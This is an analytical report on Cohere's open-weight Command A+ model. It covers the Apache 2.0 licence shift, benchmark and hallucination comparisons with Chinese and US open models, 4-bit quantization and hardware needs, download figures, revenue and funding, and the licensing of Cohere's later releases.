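Not all of Cohere's rivals were becoming more permissive. MiniMax moved from closed models to open releases in 2025, then restricted commercial use of M2.7. Ryan Lee, a MiniMax employee, said on Hugging Face that some colleagues had not wanted to publish the weights at all. He also complained that careless hosting companies had hurt MiniMax's reputation by serving degraded versions of its models. Cohere now runs the same risk, because Apache 2.0 lets anyone host Command A+.

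Hemmadi observed that OpenAI and Meta had become less open and that Alibaba was withholding its best work. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reported that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its leading Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 models while releasing those of smaller ones. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reported that Alibaba later reversed this policy and released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Moonshot, by contrast, became more restrictive in July 2026. Under its Kimi K3 licence, companies that sell access to models and have group revenue above $20 million over 12 months must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. Despite this condition, seven providers were offering K3 on OpenRouter when Willison wrote about it.

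Cohere could have set a revenue cap, letting small companies use Command A+ for free while continuing to charge large ones, as Mistral had just done with Medium 3.5. This would have attracted developers and startups while protecting the fees from banks and other big customers. Competition from free models can explain why a complete ban on commercial use had become a disadvantage, but not why Cohere also gave up the fees from its richest customers. However, a revenue cap would have left those customers needing Cohere's permission to run their own systems at a time when Frosst and Gomez were telling them not to depend on any supplier.

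## How Command A+ compares with Chinese and US open-weight models

Command A+ was a large improvement on Cohere's earlier models, but it was not among the strongest open-weight models when it came out. Several Chinese models scored well above it in general tests, and one of them could run on half as many chips. Buyers who considered only test scores and hardware costs had better free options. Command A+'s narrower strengths were that it was fast and rarely guessed.

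### Cohere's own results

Cohere mainly compared Command A+ with Command A Reasoning, which it had released nine months earlier. The first two results below come from Cohere's launch post and the third from VentureBeat's report. The descriptions follow *AI Model Evaluations*, a catalogue kept by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models.

| Test | What it measures | Command A Reasoning | Command A+ |
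|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Solving simulated technical-support cases in which the customer also has to act | 37% | 85% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Software, system administration and data tasks carried out by typed commands | 3% | 25% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 problems from an American mathematics competition | 57% | 90% |

The support test is the closest to the work Cohere's customers want an agent to do. The model has to look up an account, follow company policy and talk a customer through steps such as restarting a phone.

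The mathematics result is less convincing. The competition took place in February 2025 and the model's knowledge cutoff is 1 April 2025, so its training data could have included the problems and their answers. There is no evidence that it did, but nobody outside Cohere can check. Cohere ran each problem ten times, which reduces the effect of chance, but the rise from 57 to 90 per cent means only about ten more problems solved.

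Cohere compared Command A+ with Command A Vision on image tasks. The score on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, rose from 65.3 to 75.1 per cent. On CharXiv, which tests reasoning about charts, it rose from 46.9 to 52.7 per cent.

Command A+ was also faster than Command A Reasoning, producing up to 63 per cent more tokens per second at the same precision and load. The 4-bit version added another 47 per cent. Cohere measured these speeds on a server with eight B200 chips, but it advertises the model as able to run on one, where speeds should be lower.

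### Artificial Analysis' tests at launch

Artificial Analysis tested Command A+ before its release and gave it 37 on its Intelligence Index (*Cohere launches open weights model Command A+*, 2026). At the time, the index combined ten tests into one score. Command A+ was level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

Cohere wrote that this score beat "other leading open models", which is true of some American models but wrong in general. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) found that the ten highest-scoring open-weight models all came from China. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro led with 54.

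Command A+ was weakest in difficult science and in programming. It correctly answered about 11 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, while the three leading open models answered 34 to 36 per cent. On Terminal-Bench Hard it scored about 25 per cent, which confirms Cohere's own figure, and the same three models scored 43 to 46 per cent. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has little more than half as many weights as Command A+, scored 29 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

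Command A+ could process images, while DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax M2.7 accepted only text. Command A+ scored 63 per cent on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the MMMU image-understanding benchmark. An insurer using any of the three text-only models would have needed a second model to process scanned claim forms.

Command A+ produced about 281 tokens per second on Cohere's own service. *Open-Source Speed Demon* reports 278 for gpt-oss-120b and 442 for Nemotron 3 Super. Speed depends on the host's hardware as well as the model. By late October, Artificial Analysis measured 166 tokens per second for Command A+ on Cohere's service, still about twice the median for large open models.

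### Few wrong answers and few right ones

At launch, Command A+ scored 86 per cent for avoiding hallucination on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, medicine and finance. That was the best score of any model tested, but Command A+ answered only 9 per cent of the questions correctly.

Both figures are possible because the model can decline to answer. Artificial Analysis takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the hallucination rate as the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. The 86 per cent is the share of those questions on which the model avoids giving a wrong answer.

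Out of 1,000 questions, Command A+ would answer 90 correctly. Of the other 910, it would get about 127 (14 per cent) wrong and decline the remaining 783. The test's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Command A+ gets 9 minus 13, or −4. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score for avoiding hallucination and zero for accuracy.

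The same arithmetic gives the other shares for its rivals from their hallucination rates and overall scores. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a hallucination rate of 94 per cent and an overall score of −10. For MiniMax M2.7, Artificial Analysis reported 34 per cent and +1. The figures for GLM-5.1 come from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026).

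| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A+ | 9% | 13% | 78% | −4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24% | 22% | 54% | +2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 26% | 25% | 49% | +1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43% | 53% | 3% | −10 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro gave almost five times as many correct answers as Command A+, but also four times as many wrong ones. Command A+ made fewer mistakes because it attempted far fewer questions. When it did answer, it was right about 41 per cent of the time, slightly less often than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

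This is a reasonable trade-off for a bank whose assistant looks everything up in the bank's own files. The model needs little memorized knowledge, and a made-up interest rate would do more harm than an "I don't know." However, the test provides no documents, so it does not measure how faithfully Command A+ reports what a document contains. Without a search tool, the model would be unhelpful for factual questions.

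### Why two chips are enough

An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the chips that run a model must together hold all its weights with some room to spare. Cohere Labs lists these minimum requirements for the three versions of Command A+:

| Version | Weights alone, if all had this precision | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 436 GB | 8 | 4 |
| 8-bit | 218 GB | 4 | 2 |
| 4-bit | 109 GB | 2 | 1 |

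The real 4-bit version is larger than the 109 gigabytes in the table because Cohere rounded only the experts.

Command A+ leaves 120 of its 128 experts unused for each token. Based on the published sizes, those 120 contain 193 billion weights, or about 1.6 billion each, so all 128 contain about 206 billion. The other 12 billion weights are in the attention layers, the shared expert and other parts used for every token.

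At 4 bits, the 128 experts take 103 gigabytes. The rounding format also stores scaling factors, which add about half a bit per weight, or 13 gigabytes. The remaining 12 billion weights take 24 gigabytes at 16 bits. The total is about 140 gigabytes, or slightly less if Cohere also rounded the shared expert, so the weights fit in the 160 gigabytes of memory on two H100s.

The remaining 20 gigabytes or so have to hold the model's working data, including intermediate results it stores for each token to avoid recalculating them. In Command A+, three out of every four attention layers cover only a limited stretch of recent text, which reduces the memory needed for long documents. Even so, two H100s would probably run short of memory if many employees submitted long contracts at once.

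DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek stores the experts at 4 bits and the rest at 8. Even if every weight took only 4 bits, the model would need 800 gigabytes, more than the 640 in a server with eight H100s. A company would therefore need two such servers, or 16 chips. At the $2.39 an hour VESSL AI charged for an H100 in March, the 16 chips would cost about $27,900 a month, compared with about $3,500 for the two H100s that Command A+ needs.

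### How Cohere limited the damage from rounding

Cohere calls its 4-bit version W4A4 because it rounds both the weights and the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes) to 4 bits. Rounding the weights saves memory, and rounding the activations as well lets the chip multiply in 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster.

The version uses NVFP4, a number format from Nvidia. Apart from the sign, a 4-bit number in this format can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Weights are usually much smaller, so the format divides them into groups of 16 and gives each group a scaling factor, with a second factor for a whole block of the model. If the largest weight in a group is 0.12, the scaling factor is 0.02, because 6 times 0.02 is 0.12. A weight of 0.045 is 2.25 times the factor, which rounds to 2, so the model uses 0.04 instead.

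A single large weight makes the rounding much coarser for the other weights in its group. If the largest weight in the group were 0.9, the scaling factor would be 0.15, and the weight of 0.045 would become 0.075. Small groups limit how many weights one outlier can affect.

Long reasoning suffers most from rounding because each extra token is another chance for a serious slip. At a hypothetical average of one slip per 10,000 tokens, a 200-token reply would have a 2 per cent chance of containing at least one, compared with 63 per cent for a 10,000-token chain of reasoning.

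Cohere avoided some of these errors by rounding only the experts. They hold about 94 per cent of the weights, so keeping everything else at 16 bits takes only about 18 gigabytes more than rounding it too. Cohere also kept the stored results for earlier tokens at full precision.

Cohere reduced the remaining errors through quantization-aware distillation, which trains the rounded copy of the model to match the full-precision model's probabilities. If the full-precision model gives "approved" a probability of 70 per cent and "rejected" 20 per cent, the copy is trained to reproduce both figures, which provide more information than the correct word alone.

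Rounding complicates this kind of training because training normally relies on calculating how a tiny change in each weight would affect the result, and a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same. Cohere used a standard workaround called the straight-through estimator. The student uses rounded weights to produce its answer, but the training software ignores the rounding when it calculates the adjustments. Small adjustments add up in an unrounded copy of the weights until a weight rounds to the next available value.

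VentureBeat called the result "lossless" in its headline but "nearly lossless" in its article. Only the second description is defensible, because rounding permanently discards information, whereas lossless compression, such as a ZIP file, allows exact recovery of the original. Cohere Labs claims "negligible differences in benchmark quality and performance" between the three versions, but does not list their scores side by side.

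Tests of Nvidia's models in the same format make the claim plausible. According to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 48.2 on the Intelligence Index at full precision and 47.7 in NVFP4. Nvidia prepared its models differently, so the drop for Command A+ could be larger or smaller. A bank can measure the drop by running two versions of Command A+ on its own documents, if it can rent the larger machines for a day.

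### The rivals of May 2026

The table compares Command A+ with open-weight models available when it came out. All scores come from the version of the Intelligence Index in use that month. Models that use all their weights for every token have the same number in both columns.

| Model | Country | Total weights | Active weights | Index score | Minimum number of 80 GB H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
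| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 52 | 16 (estimate) |
| GLM-5.1 | China | 744 billion | 40 billion | 51 | 24 at 16 bits, 8 at 4 bits (estimates) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | China | 230 billion | 10 billion | 50 | 4 (estimate) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 284 billion | 13 billion | 47 | 4 (estimate) |
| Qwen3.6 27B | China | 27 billion | 27 billion | 46 | 1 (estimate) |
| Gemma 4 31B | United States | 31 billion | 31 billion | 39 | 1 (estimate) |
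| Command A+ | Canada | 218 billion | 25 billion | 37 | 2 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | United States | 121 billion | 13 billion | 36 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | 117 billion | 5 billion | 33 | 1 |

*GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks* gives the score for GLM-5.1, Design for Online's *Qwen* gives the score for Qwen3.6 27B, and Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026) gives the scores for the American models. The hardware minimum for Nemotron 3 Super comes from Intelligibberish (2026), a technology blog.

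The estimates divide the size of the weights by 80 gigabytes and round up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 chips, or to whole eight-chip servers. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026) reports that GLM-5, which is the same size as GLM-5.1, takes up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7* lists the MiniMax weights at 8 bits, which take up about 230 gigabytes.

VentureBeat argued that comparing Command A+ directly with the Chinese leaders ignored its hardware efficiency. This is a fair point about DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1, which few firms could afford to run themselves. The argument is much weaker for MiniMax M2.7, which is almost the same size as Command A+ and scored 13 points higher. A well-made 4-bit version of M2.7, with about 115 gigabytes of weights, could run on the same two H100s. However, MiniMax's licence requires companies to ask permission for commercial use.

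The argument fails against Qwen3.6 27B, which does about as much calculation per token as Command A+, needs an eighth of the storage at the same precision, and scored nine points higher. In *Qwen3.6-27B*, Willison (2026) reported that the full version takes 55.6 gigabytes, which fits on one H100, and that he had tried a compressed version that takes 16.8 gigabytes.

Buyers who ruled out Chinese models had to choose between more evenly matched models. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored two points higher than Command A+ and could run on one chip. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored one point lower than Command A+ but was considerably faster. On 31 May, 11 days after Cohere's release, Nvidia announced Nemotron 3 Ultra, which scored 48. It has 550 billion weights, so even at 4 bits each it would need at least four H100s.

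Some of Cohere's customers would still have had good reasons to prefer Command A+. The index consists mainly of English text, so it does not measure the value of the model's support for 48 languages. It would be of little use to a Latvian ministry that needs a model to read scanned forms and trace each answer to a document. Cohere also changed how the model splits text into tokens. Compared with its predecessor, Command A+ uses 20 per cent fewer tokens for the same text in Arabic, 18 per cent fewer in Japanese and 16 per cent fewer in Korean, which makes it cheaper to run in those languages.

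For general work in English, though, companies had little reason to pay to license Command A+ when stronger models were free. This supports the view that competition had reduced the value of Cohere's commercial licence. It also makes the sales strategy harder, because many engineers use such scores to choose which free models to try.

### Where the model stands in late 2026

Artificial Analysis now gives Command A+ a much lower score, mainly because its index has changed. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced τ²-Bench Telecom and Terminal-Bench Hard with harder tests and gave more weight to tasks done by agents. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added tests on long business projects and long documents and removed a science test that had become too easy. Version 5 followed on 27 October. Raschka (2026), who includes the scores in a gallery of model designs, warns that scores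 from different versions of the index may differ because of the tests as well as the models.

Scores are therefore comparable only within a row of this table.

| Index version | Command A+ | Other open-weight models on the same version |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 37 | DeepSeek V4 Pro 52; Qwen3.6 27B 46 |
| 4.3, late October 2026 | 13 | DeepSeek V4 Pro 36; Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 18; median for models over 150 billion weights 19 |
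| 5, November 2026 | 6 | MiniCPM5-15B 11; median for models over 150 billion weights 23 |

The DeepSeek model, which is older than Command A+, scored nearly three times as high on version 4.3 of the index, according to Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4-Pro*. Doubleword's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* shows that another Chinese model also outscored Command A+ with less than a sixth as many weights. Although Cohere built Command A+ for agents, it evidently performs poorly on the long, multi-step tasks that now dominate the index.

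Command A+'s score of 6 on version 5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis published in November, may be largely due to how often the model declines to answer. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10 per cent of the weight in the new index and avoiding hallucination another 5 per cent, so a model that declined every question and failed every other test would score 5. If Command A+ did as well on the updated AA-Omniscience as it had at launch, accuracy would contribute 0.9 points and avoiding hallucination 4.3. The other tests, with 85 per cent of the weight, would then have added only about one point.

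Command A+ still takes only 3.5 minutes per task on the index, compared with a median of 13.5 for large open models, and uses about half as many tokens. This saves money on simple work such as sorting support tickets, but the saving is worth little on harder tasks because the model usually fails them.

Much smaller models have overtaken Command A+. In August, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that a Qwen model with 27 billion weights had come within a point of far larger models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. MiniCPM5-15B, which scored 11 in a test that Artificial Analysis announced on 2 December, uses fewer than 4 billion weights per token.

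The leading open-weight models are now Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, followed by GLM-5.3 and Inkling 2 Small, according to Artificial Analysis. Inkling comes from Thinking Machines, an American company, so buyers who avoid Chinese models also have an option near the top. Mistral Large 4 scored 26 in Raschka's November data, more than four times Command A+'s score on the same version of the test.

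## Who used the model, and which later Cohere models were opened

Command A+ drew many downloads despite its modest test scores, but demand fell sharply after about two weeks. In June 2026, Cohere Labs' card for the 4-bit version showed 86,408 downloads in the past month. Hugging Face had already counted 84,700 by 4 June, 15 days after the release, and it counted only 1,700 more over the next week, so the average fell from about 5,600 downloads a day to about 240. Downloads of the 16-bit version slowed less, rising from 20,100 to 22,700 in the same week.

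Some of this fall was to be expected, because a company can download the model once and keep it. The totals are still small compared with those of competing models.

| Model | Country | Licence | Downloads | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A+, 4-bit | Canada | Apache 2.0 | 86,400 | 20 May to 11 June 2026 |
| Command A+, 16-bit | Canada | Apache 2.0 | 22,700 | 20 May to 11 June 2026 |
| Cohere Transcribe | Canada | Apache 2.0 | 552,000 | Month to 10 June 2026 |
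| Command A | Canada | CC-BY-NC | 2,105 | Month to 23 August 2026 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | China | MiniMax's own | 908,553 | One month in 2026 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | Apache 2.0 | About 4 million a month | Average, August 2025 to May 2026 |

The last row is Lambert and Brand's total of 37.8 million averaged over the model's first nine and a half months. The rows cover different periods, so only large differences are meaningful. MiniMax M2.7 is almost the same size as Command A+ and had about eight times as many downloads, although companies need MiniMax's permission to use it commercially. A permissive licence was evidently not enough to make Command A+ popular. If Cohere hoped to win developers back from Chinese models, the early figures were disappointing.

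### Why downloads are a poor count of users

Download counts for Command A+ have problems beyond the usual ones. A developer who tries both the 4-bit and 16-bit versions is counted twice. Another Hugging Face user has posted a copy of the 16-bit weights on a separate page, with Cohere Labs' description, and Cohere's figures do not include downloads from that page. People who use the model through a hosting company do not download it.

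Hugging Face counted more than six times as many downloads for Transcribe, Cohere's speech-recognition model, as for the 4-bit Command A+, but this does not mean that six times as many companies used it. Transcribe has only 2 billion parameters, so a dictation app can put a copy on every customer's laptop. Command A+ needs a server with at least one expensive chip.

Hugging Face also lets each account "like" a model once, which comes closer to counting people. The 4-bit Command A+ had 223 likes on 11 June, and Transcribe had 981 on 10 June. But likes measure enthusiasm rather than use. A bank's infrastructure team, for example, is unlikely to leave a like on a model it runs.

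### Outside hosts and named users

Some companies have used the new right to host and redistribute the model. FriendliAI, which runs models for other businesses, lists Cohere's 8-bit version and one from the software company Red Hat. Microsoft also offers the model. These listings show that customers can order the model, but not how many do.

Red Hat's copy repackages the model without training it for a particular job. Companies that fine-tune Command A+ on their own records have little reason to publish the result, so the number of public derivatives would understate, perhaps greatly, how much companies adapt the model.

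Named users are harder to find. Cohere's customers include Bell Canada, Fujitsu, the Royal Bank of Canada, TD Bank and PwC, but its customer list does not show which of them run Command A+ or whether any started with the free weights. Companies that run the model on their own machines do not have to tell Cohere, so their use may leave no public record.

### Revenue and customers

Dina (2026), in *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere’s record C$7bn Series E*, reported Cohere's own figures for its growth. Annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts, rose by more than 165 per cent in the year to the end of September 2026. The number of customers rose twentyfold to 300.

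Earlier reports put annualised revenue at $100 million in May 2025 and $240 million at the end of that year. If the September 2025 figure was between the two, 165 per cent growth would bring revenue to between $265 million and $636 million a year later.

The customer figure is odd because a twentyfold rise to 300 implies that Cohere had only about 15 customers in the autumn of 2025, paying an average of at least $6.7 million a year each. Revenue grew much less than the number of customers, so the average payment per customer is now about 13 per cent of what it was then. Cohere may have added many small customers, which would fit Frosst's prediction that free weights would bring in business. It may also count only some kinds of customer, such as those that use North.

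Command A+ was available for only the last 19 weeks of that year. Banks and ministries often take months to agree a contract, so many of the deals signed by September probably began before the licence changed. Revenue growth did not visibly speed up either. Sacra's *Cohere* estimates that recurring revenue rose by 287 per cent in 2025, from $62 million to $240 million, when the best Command weights were still under a non-commercial licence. Growth rates usually fall as companies get bigger, so the slowdown is not evidence that the new licence hurt sales.

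Sacra attributes the latest growth to new customers and larger contracts after the launch of North. This supports Frosst's claim that Cohere can earn its money from the software around a model. But North came out 16 months before Command A+, and its customers may have bought it without trying the free weights.

Demand for suppliers outside the United States rose for a reason unrelated to the licence. The US government's order against Anthropic in June brought Cohere many enquiries. The worry about foreign control that Gomez described to Nolan that month would have helped Cohere under either licence.

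Acquisitions make later results even harder to interpret. Cohere announced on 13 November that it had completed four in 2026. Besides Aleph Alpha, it bought Reliant AI, which works in biopharma and healthcare, AISLE, whose software finds and repairs security flaws, and cubic, which reviews code with AI. The Aleph Alpha deal was still awaiting regulatory approval in mid-September, so the September revenue figure probably excludes that company's revenue. Year-end figures will presumably include it.

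A stock-market listing could clear some of this up, because Cohere would have to publish audited accounts, perhaps with separate figures for licences, North and hosting. But Gomez told the *Wall Street Journal* in November that the timing of a listing was uncertain, according to BetaKit's *Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?* (2026), which judged that Cohere was in no rush now that it had government money.

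### The October 2026 funding round

Cohere (2026) announced on 29 October that it had completed the first part of a funding round with a target of up to C$7 billion. It described this as the largest private financing for a Canadian technology company. Cohere would not say how much investors had committed, though its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first part included "most of it".

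Cohere put its valuation at C$35.7 billion, while Bloomberg reported US$20.5 billion. Bloomberg's figure excludes the new funding round, which could reach US$5 billion. Adding that amount gives US$25.5 billion, which matches Cohere's figure at C$1.40 per US dollar, the rate implied by the round's reported sizes in the two currencies.

The companies of Schwarz Group, Aleph Alpha's backer, led the round with the $600 million they had committed earlier. Nvidia, Bell Ventures and several investment firms also took part. The Canadian government agreed to invest up to US$1.14 billion, the sum that Potter (2026) gave in Canadian dollars in *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere*. If the whole round closes at the stated valuation, Canada will own about 4.5 per cent of the company.

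In return, Cohere plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and spend about $1.2 billion on computing infrastructure there by 2030. None of the reported commitments concerns how it licenses its models. Prime Minister Mark Carney justified the investment on the grounds that the most powerful AI systems belong to very few companies in very few countries. Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE* reported that the money should help Cohere build frontier models, models that can compete with the most capable in the world.

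Investors were therefore backing a Canadian and European alternative to the American and Chinese leaders, and might well have done so even if Command A+ had stayed non-commercial. They valued Cohere at 40 to 96 times the annual revenue estimated above, so it will have to earn far more. That could push it to give more models away to attract customers, or to charge for its best ones.

### The licences of later models

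Cohere did not adopt Apache 2.0 for everything it released after Command A+. The dates up to August come from Cohere's *Release Notes* (2026).

| Model | Released in 2026 | What it does | Parameters | Terms for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Mini Code | 9 June | Writes and edits software | 30 billion, 3 billion active | Apache 2.0 |
| Transcribe Arabic | 7 July | Turns Arabic speech into text | 2 billion | Apache 2.0 |
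| Parse | 27 August | Turns documents into structured text | 2.3 billion | Not released |
| North Small Translate | 10 September | Translates over 50 languages | 218 billion, 25 billion active | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| Embed 5 Pro and Fast | Autumn | Turn text and images into searchable numbers | Not stated | Not released |
| Rerank 5 Pro and Fast | Autumn | Order search results by relevance | Not stated | Not released |
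| Transcribe 2 and Transcribe 2 Nano | 7 December | Turn speech into text | 450 million for Nano | Apache 2.0 |

Cohere's *Introducing North Mini Code* (2026) presented the coding model as the first of a new family, 20 days after the release of Command A+, the last model in the old one. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for North Mini Code* confirms the Apache licence. The model was less popular than Command A+ had been at launch. On 15 September, Cohere Labs' page showed about 13,800 downloads in a month across its three versions, but the model was already three months old by then.

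Parse is a borderline case. Cohere sells it through its own service, Model Vault, Microsoft and Amazon. InfoQ (2026) reported that developers can test it on their own machines with North-Micro-Vision-Instruct, the open-weight model it is based on. However, Cohere calls that architecture proprietary in its documentation. Both descriptions could be right if Cohere released the base model but not the version it trained to read documents.

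Parse, Embed and Rerank all help a language model find and read a company's files. Cohere already sold earlier versions of Embed and Rerank, so it was not closing models that had been open. The division fits the commercial explanation well, because Cohere gives away models that create demand for search and sells the search models. Cohere also directs production users to Model Vault in its release notes for North Mini Code and Transcribe Arabic.

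The division fits Frosst's principle less well. The numbers that Embed produces work only with models that share the same numerical scheme, as the Pro and Fast versions of Embed 5 do. A bank that had indexed ten million documents with Embed 5 would have to process them all again to switch to a rival's model.

Cohere cannot cut off access to a downloaded copy of Command A+, as it has with models on its own platform. In September 2025 it announced that it was ending fine-tuning there and that customers would lose access to models they had already fine-tuned. On 4 April 2026 it retired three second-generation Embed models, and requests to them began to fail. Customers can run Rerank 5 on their own machines, but they have to arrange this with Cohere's sales team, as with the older Command models.

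### The non-commercial translation model

North Small Translate is the clearest exception to Cohere's move to open licences. Cohere's *Introducing North Small Translate* (2026) offers the weights for "research and non-commercial use" and invites businesses to consider a commercial licence. Cohere's documentation lists the licence as CC BY-NC 4.0. Less than four months after releasing Command A+, Cohere was again selling commercial licences for downloadable weights.

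The translation model has the same number of total and active parameters as Command A+, and its 4-bit version runs on the same two H100s or single B200. Cohere may have made it by further training Command A+, or an earlier stage of that model, on translation, but has not confirmed this.

The most likely reason for the restriction is that Cohere developed the model with RWS, a language-services company that offers the model to businesses through its own product, Language Weaver. RWS' researchers and language experts helped shape it. A free commercial licence would have let RWS' competitors sell it too.

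Another possible reason is that Cohere gives away models in fields where free rivals are as good and charges where it has a lead. In Cohere's tests, graded by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, North Small Translate scored 83.6 out of 100. That was narrowly ahead of Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.5-397B, which is free for commercial use and scored 81.6, and the paid service DeepL, which scored 81.4. All three scores fall in the 80 to 100 band of Cohere's scoring guide, which covers translations that are perfect or have only minor errors.

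In speech recognition, by contrast, Cohere has not charged for the weights even of models it says lead their field. It released Transcribe 2 under Apache 2.0, though it reports that the model makes fewer errors in English than any other open-weight model. It also gave away Transcribe Arabic, which it described as the most accurate open model for that language. Transcribe 2 is available to users of North and Compass, so Cohere can still earn money when customers search or summarise the recordings.

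The restriction is awkward for a model that Cohere calls "sovereign". A ministry that translates letters to citizens may be able to use the model without paying, since the licence depends on whether a use aims at commercial advantage, but a bank that translates loan documents cannot. The bank could use Command A+ without paying for a licence, but according to Cohere's own comparison, a translation task costs about half a cent with Command A+, nearly eight times as much as with North Small Translate.

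On 15 September, five days after the translation model's release, Cohere Labs' page showed 176 downloads for its three versions combined. Command A+ averaged about 35,000 downloads per five days over its first 15 days. The licence may explain part of this gap, because businesses had less reason to try a model they could not use. But a translation model also appeals to fewer people than a general one.

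### The older Command weights

Cohere did not extend the new licence to its earlier models. On 23 August 2026, three months after the release of Command A+, Cohere Labs' model card for Command A still listed CC-BY-NC and the acceptable use policy, and the download form was still in place. Cohere announced no new licence for any older Command model in its release notes up to November.

Command A can take in twice as much text at once as Command A+, so a law firm that wants to compare very long contracts might prefer the older model, but it would have to buy a licence. Cohere may be protecting its existing customer contracts. In April 2026 it was still recommending Command A and Command A Reasoning to users of models it had retired.

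That reason is weaker for the original Command R and Command R+, which Cohere began phasing out of its own service in September 2025. Cohere would probably have given up little by opening their weights, and doing so would have been an easy way to act on the principle that people should own the AI they use.

### Promises about future releases

The closest thing to a promise is Frosst's post on X in July, when Cohere signed the open letter on open weights. According to BetaKit, he wrote that Cohere releases "open-weight and open-source models" and added, "We will keep doing that." North Small Translate, released less than seven weeks later, is consistent with this wording because anyone can download its weights. Frosst did not promise that businesses could use every model for free or that Cohere's best model would always be open.

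He also told BetaKit's podcast that open releases put Cohere's models in the hands of consumers, whom the company otherwise hardly reaches because it sells North mainly to businesses. Small models that run on a laptop, such as the speech and coding models, serve that purpose best. Reaching consumers is a weaker reason to open a very large model that only a company or government could run.

Cohere may soon have to make that choice. It had not released a general-purpose successor to Command A+ by early December. It labels a translation model with 218 billion parameters "Small", which suggests it plans larger ones. Model Vault already runs rivals' models, and the sample code in Cohere's *Open Models and Regional Serving in Model Vault* calls DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rather than Command A+, so Cohere can earn hosting income whatever licence it chooses for its next model.
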